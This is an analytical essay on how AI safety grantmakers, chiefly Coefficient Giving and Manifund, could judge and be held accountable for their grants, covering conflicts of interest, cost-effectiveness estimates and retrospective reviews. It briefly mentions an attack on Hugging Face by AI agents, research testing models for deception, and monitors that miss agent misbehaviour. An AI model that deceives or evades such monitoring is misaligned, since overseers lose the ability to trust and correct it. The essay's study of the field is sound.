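Another objection is that a rich donor can settle questions that other people expected to have a say in, even if every grant does good. Cash bail, for example, is a matter for voters, legislators and elected prosecutors, but a large donor can fund the campaigners on one side. People who lose such an argument have reason to resent how they lost, even if the new policy is better. According to Forbes India, Tuna regards her own access to such wealth as accidental.

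Supporters can reply that the other side also has donors and that legislators still have to vote. That is a good reply in a crowded debate like the one over prisons, but it is less convincing in AI safety, where a single funder can largely decide which ideas anybody works on. However, a few companies are already making decisions about AI that affect everyone, and grants to people who scrutinise them may spread power more widely. The objection about unequal power is therefore strongest against grants that buy a private say in another organisation's decisions, and weakest against grants whose results everyone can read and use.

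### Whether written estimates would make a funder answerable

Publishing a cost-effectiveness estimate for every grant would help with the complaint about the funder's reasoning. A critic who thinks a programme raises crime could point out that the estimate has no line for crime and ask what number belongs there. Open Philanthropy's write-up on OpenAI has no estimate in which a critic could ask the same about speeding up AI.

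In a later online argument about that grant, people tried to estimate its effects. One defender supposed that it had made the race to powerful AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. A critic replied that he would instinctively expect a 0.1% speed-up to do more harm than the 5% did good, though he wasn't sure. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour and 0.1% is nearly four days. Another defender guessed that people from the effective altruism movement who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years, but he didn't blame the grant for most of that. If the grant's implied endorsement caused even 1% of a one-year speed-up, that would also be nearly four days.

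The numbers showed that the disagreement is about how many people joined OpenAI because of the grant and what their work did, but nobody has the data to resolve it. An honest estimate of this grant would have had a range wide enough to include both great success and disaster.

Estimates can also make a weak decision look rigorous. If an enthusiastic analyst multiplies five uncertain inputs, each set 1.5 times too high, every input would seem reasonable but the result would be 7.6 times too high. A funder that decides before calculating can nearly always find a version of the estimate that clears its bar. Funders may also keep important inputs private, as Open Philanthropy did with the moral weights behind its spending on animals.

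An estimate matters because somebody can act on it. GiveWell relies on many donors, and one who finds a mistake in its spreadsheet can give elsewhere. A reader who finds a mistake in a Coefficient Giving calculation can write a blog post about it. Staff have often engaged with critics and may well change their minds, but they don't have to. Estimates would probably help more with accountability if staff recorded them before making a decision, included forecasts that later events could prove wrong, and then published the failures alongside the successes.

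### One large funder and money from AI

All three complaints had become more pressing in AI safety by 2026. Coefficient Giving dominates the field's funding and now needs fewer people to approve a grant, so fewer colleagues can notice when a grantmaker is too close to an applicant.

Concentration also affects who is willing to complain. The people best able to judge alignment grants are mostly alignment researchers, and most of them work for organisations that the funder supports or might support. Even without fear of deliberate punishment, a small chance of annoying the main source of money is enough to keep them quiet. Open Philanthropy raised a similar concern in 2017, saying that it often hesitated to supply too large a share of an organisation's income and was less comfortable with its share at other AI safety grantees than at OpenAI. It has since moved far from that position, as Resolution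 so far depends on Coefficient Giving alone.

Much of the new money also depends on the companies that the research is supposed to check. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Redwood Research could examine the attack on Hugging Face with money from a funder that owns no part of OpenAI. But if the next wave of donors made their fortunes at AI companies, the critics' budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies they criticise.

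The conflict of interest is strongest at the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion is the paper value of its 26% stake in OpenAI's business. If research it funded lowered the stake's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, roughly five times what it may spend this year on the programme that includes AI safety. Its staff may ignore this entirely, as a charity that took its purpose seriously would. But an outsider choosing a funder for research critical of OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer an independent one.

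### Public records and outside powers

The most common remedy is to publish lists of grants. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, organised by grant, funder and recipient, with charts. It is the right tool for measuring how concentrated the funding is, because a funder's share of the total can't be calculated from its own list alone.

A grant database built from public sources misses private donors who announce nothing, and it can include rejected applicants only if funders name them. Even a complete entry for the OpenAI grant, with the recipient, year and amount, would leave out the shared house, the engagement and the advisers who worked for the grantee. Grant lists are most useful for finding out where the money went. They contain little information about why funders gave it and almost none about who knew whom.

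Published grant records are also useful to a funder's opponents. The report on criminal justice reform gives exact dollar amounts for small grants made years earlier, presumably drawn from such records. Disclosure worked here as a means of accountability, because a hostile critic added up the money and the funder had to explain itself.

Follow-up reports can describe a grant's results, which lists can't. Open Philanthropy (2017) published one on its $1,186,000 contribution to a 2015 research competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. It covers what the funder's involvement changed, which projects existed because of its money and what the funder learned. The grantee's staff reviewed that text before publication too. A comparable public review of the OpenAI grant, even with the confidential parts removed, would have answered more of Hoffman's questions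 than any database.

Strong remedies come from outside philanthropy. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure its business in October 2025, and they used that requirement to secure lasting powers. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, they can meet the non-profit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and must get 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. They also hired their own financial advisers to check that the non-profit's share was fair.

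Those officials gained their leverage because a charity was giving up some control of a very valuable company. An ordinary grantmaking foundation seldom needs approval for anything so large. The officials' powers also concern whether OpenAI's non-profit keeps its commitments, not whether its grants are wise. For a funder like Coefficient Giving, the nearest thing to an outside check is a second funder with enough money and expertise to support people the first rejects and people who criticise it. Regranting and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already do some of this on a much smaller scale.

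## What an alignment funder can learn without outcome data

A second large funder could check Coefficient Giving's choices only if it could tell good alignment grants from bad ones. Like Coefficient Giving, it would know who received money, what they published and where they worked next. Neither would have outcome data, because the outcome is a catastrophe the grants are supposed to prevent.

### Why the outcome may never arrive

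Suppose supporters of alignment research think that a decade of grants has cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, while sceptics think the grants did nothing. The decade then passes without a catastrophe. Supporters gave that result a probability of 91% and sceptics gave it 90%, so an observer who began at 50% should now think there is a 50.3% chance that the supporters are right. A safe decade is even weaker evidence about a single grant. If $100 million cuts the risk by 0.02 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, a safe decade moves the observer from 50% to 50.006%.

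Larger claims are easier to test, but a safe decade can also mean that there was little danger. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to three views: the grants cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the risk stayed at 50% throughout, or it was never more than 1%. After a safe decade, the observer should assign 41% probability to the risk having always been small, 38% to the grants having worked, and 21% to the risk having stayed at 50%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the view that the grants worked, but the funder might not survive to use it.

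Smaller failures can partly substitute for the missing outcome data. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a funder could ask whether any method it had paid for would have stopped the agents. The answer would apply to the systems of 2026, but many alignment grants concern systems that nobody has built.

Experts may disagree about whether research helped even when its results are plain to see. Some alignment researchers worked on training models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method helped make ChatGPT possible. One critic on LessWrong guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of this to human feedback. Another participant thought developers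 would have tried the method anyway, but was more persuaded by the criticism that researchers could have waited, because most follow-up work hadn't succeeded with models the size of GPT-3. The participant had expected some of the follow-up methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need.

The expectation about model size turned out to be wrong, but observing events can't settle the main dispute, because it is about what would have happened without the research and how much harm faster progress does.

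### Signals that arrive sooner

Adoption by AI companies is the intermediate signal closest to the final aim, because research can't make a system safe unless somebody uses it. Manifund cites two small regrants from July 2023. Neuronpedia received $2,500 for a game and later built tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom received $25,000, released a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

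That is a lot of use for $27,500, but companies adopt what helps them, and a tool for finding out why a model fails can also help make the model more powerful. Companies widely adopted training on human feedback, and its critics consider that adoption harmful. Companies are also unlikely to adopt research that makes their products look dangerous, so a lack of adoption doesn't show that the research is useless.

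Citations have a similar problem, and the funder can influence them. If an organisation that supplies most of a field's money backs a topic, more people will work on it and cite one another. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark began with a $190,000 regrant in January 2024 to a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. Manifund calls it the standard benchmark for research on making models unlearn such knowledge. Its popularity is good evidence that researchers needed a shared test, but weak evidence that a model that scores well is safe.

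Careers are easier to count. Berger reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that over 80% of the scholars from MATS, a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, have gone on to work in AI safety and security. His organisation first supported the programme in 2019. The figure suggests that few places go to people who soon lose interest, but it doesn't show how many fellows entered the field because of the programme, since applicants usually want to work on alignment already. If 60 of 100 fellows would have entered the field anyway, the programme added about 20 people, and if 75 would have, it added about five. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of their research.

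### What reviews of past grants found

A review can combine several signals and judge each grant as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund supports many individuals and small projects. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) judged 23 of its grants at least two years after they were made, relying mainly on brief web searches.

| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
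| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, although the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money. The rate could be as high as 74% if all six grants with little information went well. This is possible, because he followed up on some grants that seemed to have produced nothing and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

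Sempere's categories depend on what somebody expected, and the fund had not written down its expectations. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a respondent from the fund said that it had not historically made forecasts of grant outcomes, and that five rather disagreeable people need a long time to agree on a sensible definition of success. Sempere therefore had to supply the expectations himself after the results were in.

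One grant paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected based on this intermediate signal, but noted that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which was still uncertain.

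Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, then acknowledged that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A funder that expected nine failures in ten should instead conclude either that these grants were much safer than it intended or that "success" here meant something far smaller than a hit. The more useful finding was that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. Sempere kept his grant-by-grant judgments private to avoid hurting the grantees, though he showed them to some of the fund's managers.

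Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) reviews grants made through Manifund, where he worked. They include $143,200 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the team that became Timaeus, which wanted to find out whether studying abrupt changes during a model's training could help with alignment. Richardson said he wasn't well placed to judge the idea's chances and gave weight to endorsements from respected researchers. He still concluded that the approach had proved worthwhile, citing the team's papers and its talks at AI companies.

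He was more critical of a $9,000 regrant for a 2024 survey of AI safety research. The survey came out on time but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as its predecessor, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. One of the two regrantors was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. If a funder collected such second thoughts from all its grantmakers, it would have information that view counts and votes can't provide.

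For its 2026 review, Manifund asked an AI tool, Claude Cowork, to rank its past regrants, and put six of the tool's top eight on its own list of hits. Such a tool can read far more grant records than a human reviewer, but it relies largely on the same signals, namely papers, users and later grants. Its agreement with Manifund therefore adds little evidence about whether those signals track safety.

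Grants are hard to score when grantees change direction. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one team reported making a statistical method for clinical trials about ten million times more efficient. The team then switched to AI safety because of GPT-4, and two members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. An alignment funder might count this grant as a hit, even though someone who wanted better clinical trials might be disappointed.

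Some failures never reach a public review. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* mentions grants that grantmakers told its writer they regretted, including advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. The article doesn't identify the grants, and its writer used to work for Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Grantmakers evidently learn from their mistakes, but other funders can't do the same unless they hear about them.

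### A 53-fold return

Later funding is the signal that looks most like a venture capitalist's profit. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 grants to Timaeus as an investment. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that:

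*$160 million × 20% = $32 million*

*$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53*

*$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million*

Manifund's entire regranting budget to date was $5.2 million, so Manifund concludes that this one stake more than paid for the programme. The comparison is fair because the budget includes the cost of the failures.

The calculation assumes that an organisation sells the same share of its "impact" each year, so its value grows in proportion to the money it raises. Unlike a start-up's accounts, it doesn't reduce the early donors' share when later donors arrive. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

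| Assumption | Value of Manifund's stake |
|---|---|
| As published | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves 50% of the credit | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only Resolution's unconditional $108 million counts | $5.15 million |
| Donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each take a 10% share | $5.6 million |
| Donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each take a 20% share | $3.9 million |

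Manifund chose 20% as a cautious figure because about half of Resolution's founders seemed to come from Timaeus. Even so, three of the five changes put the stake below $5.2 million.

Using the size of a grant to measure value is a bigger problem. A cost-effectiveness estimate divides by the grant because it is a cost, but Manifund treats Resolution's grant as the measure of Resolution's value. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, it would be twice as cost-effective, but Manifund's return would fall by half. Grants also grow when the funder has more to give. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, so an organisation that only kept its share would seem to repay its 2024 donors sixfold.

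Unlike a start-up investor, Coefficient Giving will get no money back, so its $160 million is evidence only of what its grantmakers believe. Manifund has shown that a large funder came to agree with its regrantors, which is some evidence that the regrantors have good judgment. But the two opinions aren't independent. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, told Richardson that Manifund's public support probably played a significant role in winning later grants.

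Manifund makes a similar estimate for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It guesses that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, so it values its 2023 regrants to Apollo at about ten times their cost. Those investors presumably do want their money back, so the price they paid is real evidence, but only of expected profit.

Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway and credited Manifund with an earlier start. If that start came three months sooner and Resolution spends its grant evenly over two years, a fifth of three months' spending is $4 million. Crediting Manifund with all of that gives an excellent return of 28 times its stake, but $4 million is less than Manifund's total budget.

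In the online discussion of Manifund's argument, a commenter suggested that when a large funder supports a project, part of its grant should repay the small funder that came first. Small funders would then stop avoiding projects that Coefficient Giving might support later. But like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, they would gain by guessing what a larger funder likes, which would make the larger funder's later approval even weaker evidence.

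### When intuition becomes skill

If the signals are this ambiguous, a funder might trust grantmakers with long experience. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who judge well, expected to disagree about when experience produces skill but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that the situation has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and that the expert needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

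Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, because infected babies show subtle signs and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. People who predict distant political events meet neither condition. A person's confidence doesn't show which group they belong to. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less sure when making them.

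Alignment grantmakers meet the conditions for developing skilled judgment in only part of their work. Within a year or two they can see whether a founder hired good people and published anything, but they don't find out whether the research made a catastrophe less likely. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that this can make them overconfident. A financial analyst who is good at predicting a company's sales may wrongly believe that she can also spot an underpriced share. A grantmaker who has picked several successful founders could likewise overestimate their ability to judge research directions.

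The funder's skill at picking people also needs checking. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select staff.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologists describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A grantmaker's predictions can also come true because of what she does. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers who find employees, board members and coaches for their grantees. If the grantee then thrives and a rejected applicant takes another job, both events seem to confirm the grantmaker's judgment.

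Formulas often do better than experts where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies in which statistical methods did better than human judgment in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in eight. This evidence doesn't support using a cost-effectiveness estimate for alignment, because statistical methods learn from many similar cases with a measurable outcome, in fairly stable conditions. An alignment estimate has no such cases, and its probabilities come from the same people whose intuition the funder wanted to check.

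### Whether a large upside makes up for it

A simple example can test Berger's claim in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a large enough upside makes up for the lack of learning. A funder spends 1 unit a year for ten years on ten research approaches, only one of which works. Without feedback, it divides the money evenly, and the working approach gets 1 unit in total. If the funder could identify that approach after two years and then fund nothing else, the approach would get 0.2 units in the first two years and 8 units afterwards, about eight times as much as without feedback.

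Even without learning, a cause whose payoffs are more than eight times as large would be the better choice. Supporters of alignment research believe its payoffs are far larger than that. If they are right, Berger's claim easily holds as an argument for entering the field, but like Karnofsky's best-case question, it doesn't help a funder choose between alignment grants.

The claim also fails if the funder is wrong about the direction of its effect. Suppose a line of research has a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 45% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Over ten years, the funder expects a gain of 1 unit. If it learned the truth after one year and stopped any harmful work, it would expect a gain of about 5. Making the stakes 100 times larger multiplies both figures by 100, so the expected gain with learning is still about five times the gain without it. If the odds are really 45%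 good and 55% harm, the expected result without learning is a loss of 1 unit, and larger stakes increase the loss. The disputes about human feedback and the OpenAI grant are about whether the effect was good or harmful.

Slow feedback is much less of a problem than no feedback. Open Philanthropy began supporting campaigners for more housing in 2015, and it took ten years before California passed a law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. But anyone can read the law and count the homes built under it.

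### The two procedures on the same ground

AI safety grantmakers mostly choose grants using what 80,000 Hours describes as a mixture of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They still make calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass. They can later check these calculations against what happened, and so improve with practice.

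According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving's 2,000-fold bar applies only to global health and wellbeing. The writer infers that the funder can't regard its AI safety grants as much less effective, because otherwise it wouldn't make them. This may be right about what the funder believes, but it isn't independent evidence that those beliefs are true.

A written estimate and a grantmaker's judgment expose different mistakes.

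| Mistake | Written estimate | Grantmaker's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | Any reader can notice | Colleagues notice only if she explains her reasoning |
| Treating similar grants differently | Readers can compare the inputs | Hard to detect without scores |
| Misjudging what a team will produce | Events correct the number | Events correct her if she wrote a forecast |
| Misjudging whether the work reduces risk | Readers can dispute the number, but events don't correct it | Events don't correct her, and others may not know her view |
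| Ignoring a fact that is hard to quantify | Likely | Less likely |

The last row covers, for example, an applicant whose previous project collapsed because he screamed at his staff, but who now seems to get on with his team. A grantmaker can ask his former colleagues about him and decide how much his past behavior matters. Adding a 10% penalty to the model would contribute little.

The fourth row matters most for alignment. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of being finished, a 50% chance of working if finished, and a 1% chance of mattering in a catastrophe if it works. For a theory project, the same chances are 30%, 20% and 20%. The combined chance is 0.4% for the tool and 1.2% for the theory, so at equal cost the theory looks three times as good. If the theory's last figure should be 2%, its total falls to 0.12% and the tool is more than three times as good. A decade of careful forecasting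 could correct the 80% and the 30%, but not the last figures. A grantmaker who simply preferred theory would be making the same bet without giving critics a number to dispute.

A premortem helps with either procedure and doesn't need outcome data. In this technique, which Klein devised, the members of a team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it partly because people tend to suppress their doubts once an organisation has committed itself. A premortem might have led Open Philanthropy to include the missing paragraph about speeding up AI in its account of its OpenAI grant.

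### Which grants give early answers

Funders get the earliest feedback from tools, benchmarks and training programmes. They can see whether researchers use a tool, whether a benchmark separates strong methods from weak ones, and whether fellows find research jobs. These results are ambiguous as evidence of safety, but a tool with no users or a course whose graduates all leave the field has probably failed. Funders can therefore use early results to spot failures more reliably than hits.

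Theory is different because mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, which gives a funder feedback on the quality of the work. But it may stay unclear for years whether the theorem applies to a real AI system. Timaeus's first grant handled this by aiming only to decide whether the research direction was worth pursuing. A funder can judge that sooner if it knows someone competent who has no stake in the answer.

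Outcome data is scarcest for research on AI far more capable than people. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems, which do not yet exist to test it on. A funder that insisted on early feedback would rule out much of this work and drift towards tools that companies might have paid for anyway. But if it ignored feedback, it could not tell when to stop supporting a theory that was making no progress. Grants that promise different kinds of evidence need different tests, and it would be unreasonable to compare a theorem with a software library by number of downloads.

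### What short timelines change

Learning is worth less when there is less time to use it. In the example with ten research approaches, identifying the right one after two years multiplied the money it received over a decade by about eight. If dangerous systems arrive after three years, the same discovery multiplies that money by four, and if they arrive within two, the discovery comes too late.

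The value of early funding supports acting on judgment now instead of waiting for outcome data. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will have only a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months sooner is very valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

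Faster grantmaking also makes it harder to learn from grants. Shorter investigations leave fewer written reasons to compare with the results, and when fewer people have to approve a grant, fewer colleagues remember what the grantmaker expected. Coefficient Giving offers its growing spending as a proxy for how many exciting opportunities it is finding, while acknowledging that moving money isn't its goal. But spending is a poor proxy when the funder has deliberately made grants easier to approve.

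Faster AI progress makes experiments on current systems more informative, because those systems are closer to the ones that worry funders. A monitoring method that misses misbehaviour by today's agents is unlikely to catch it in more capable ones, so a funder can learn within months that the method isn't ready. A method that works on today's agents might still fail on later ones.

At Coefficient Giving, a team led by Claire Zabel works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates. If it arrives later, there will still be years to check the forecasts that grantmakers write down in 2026.
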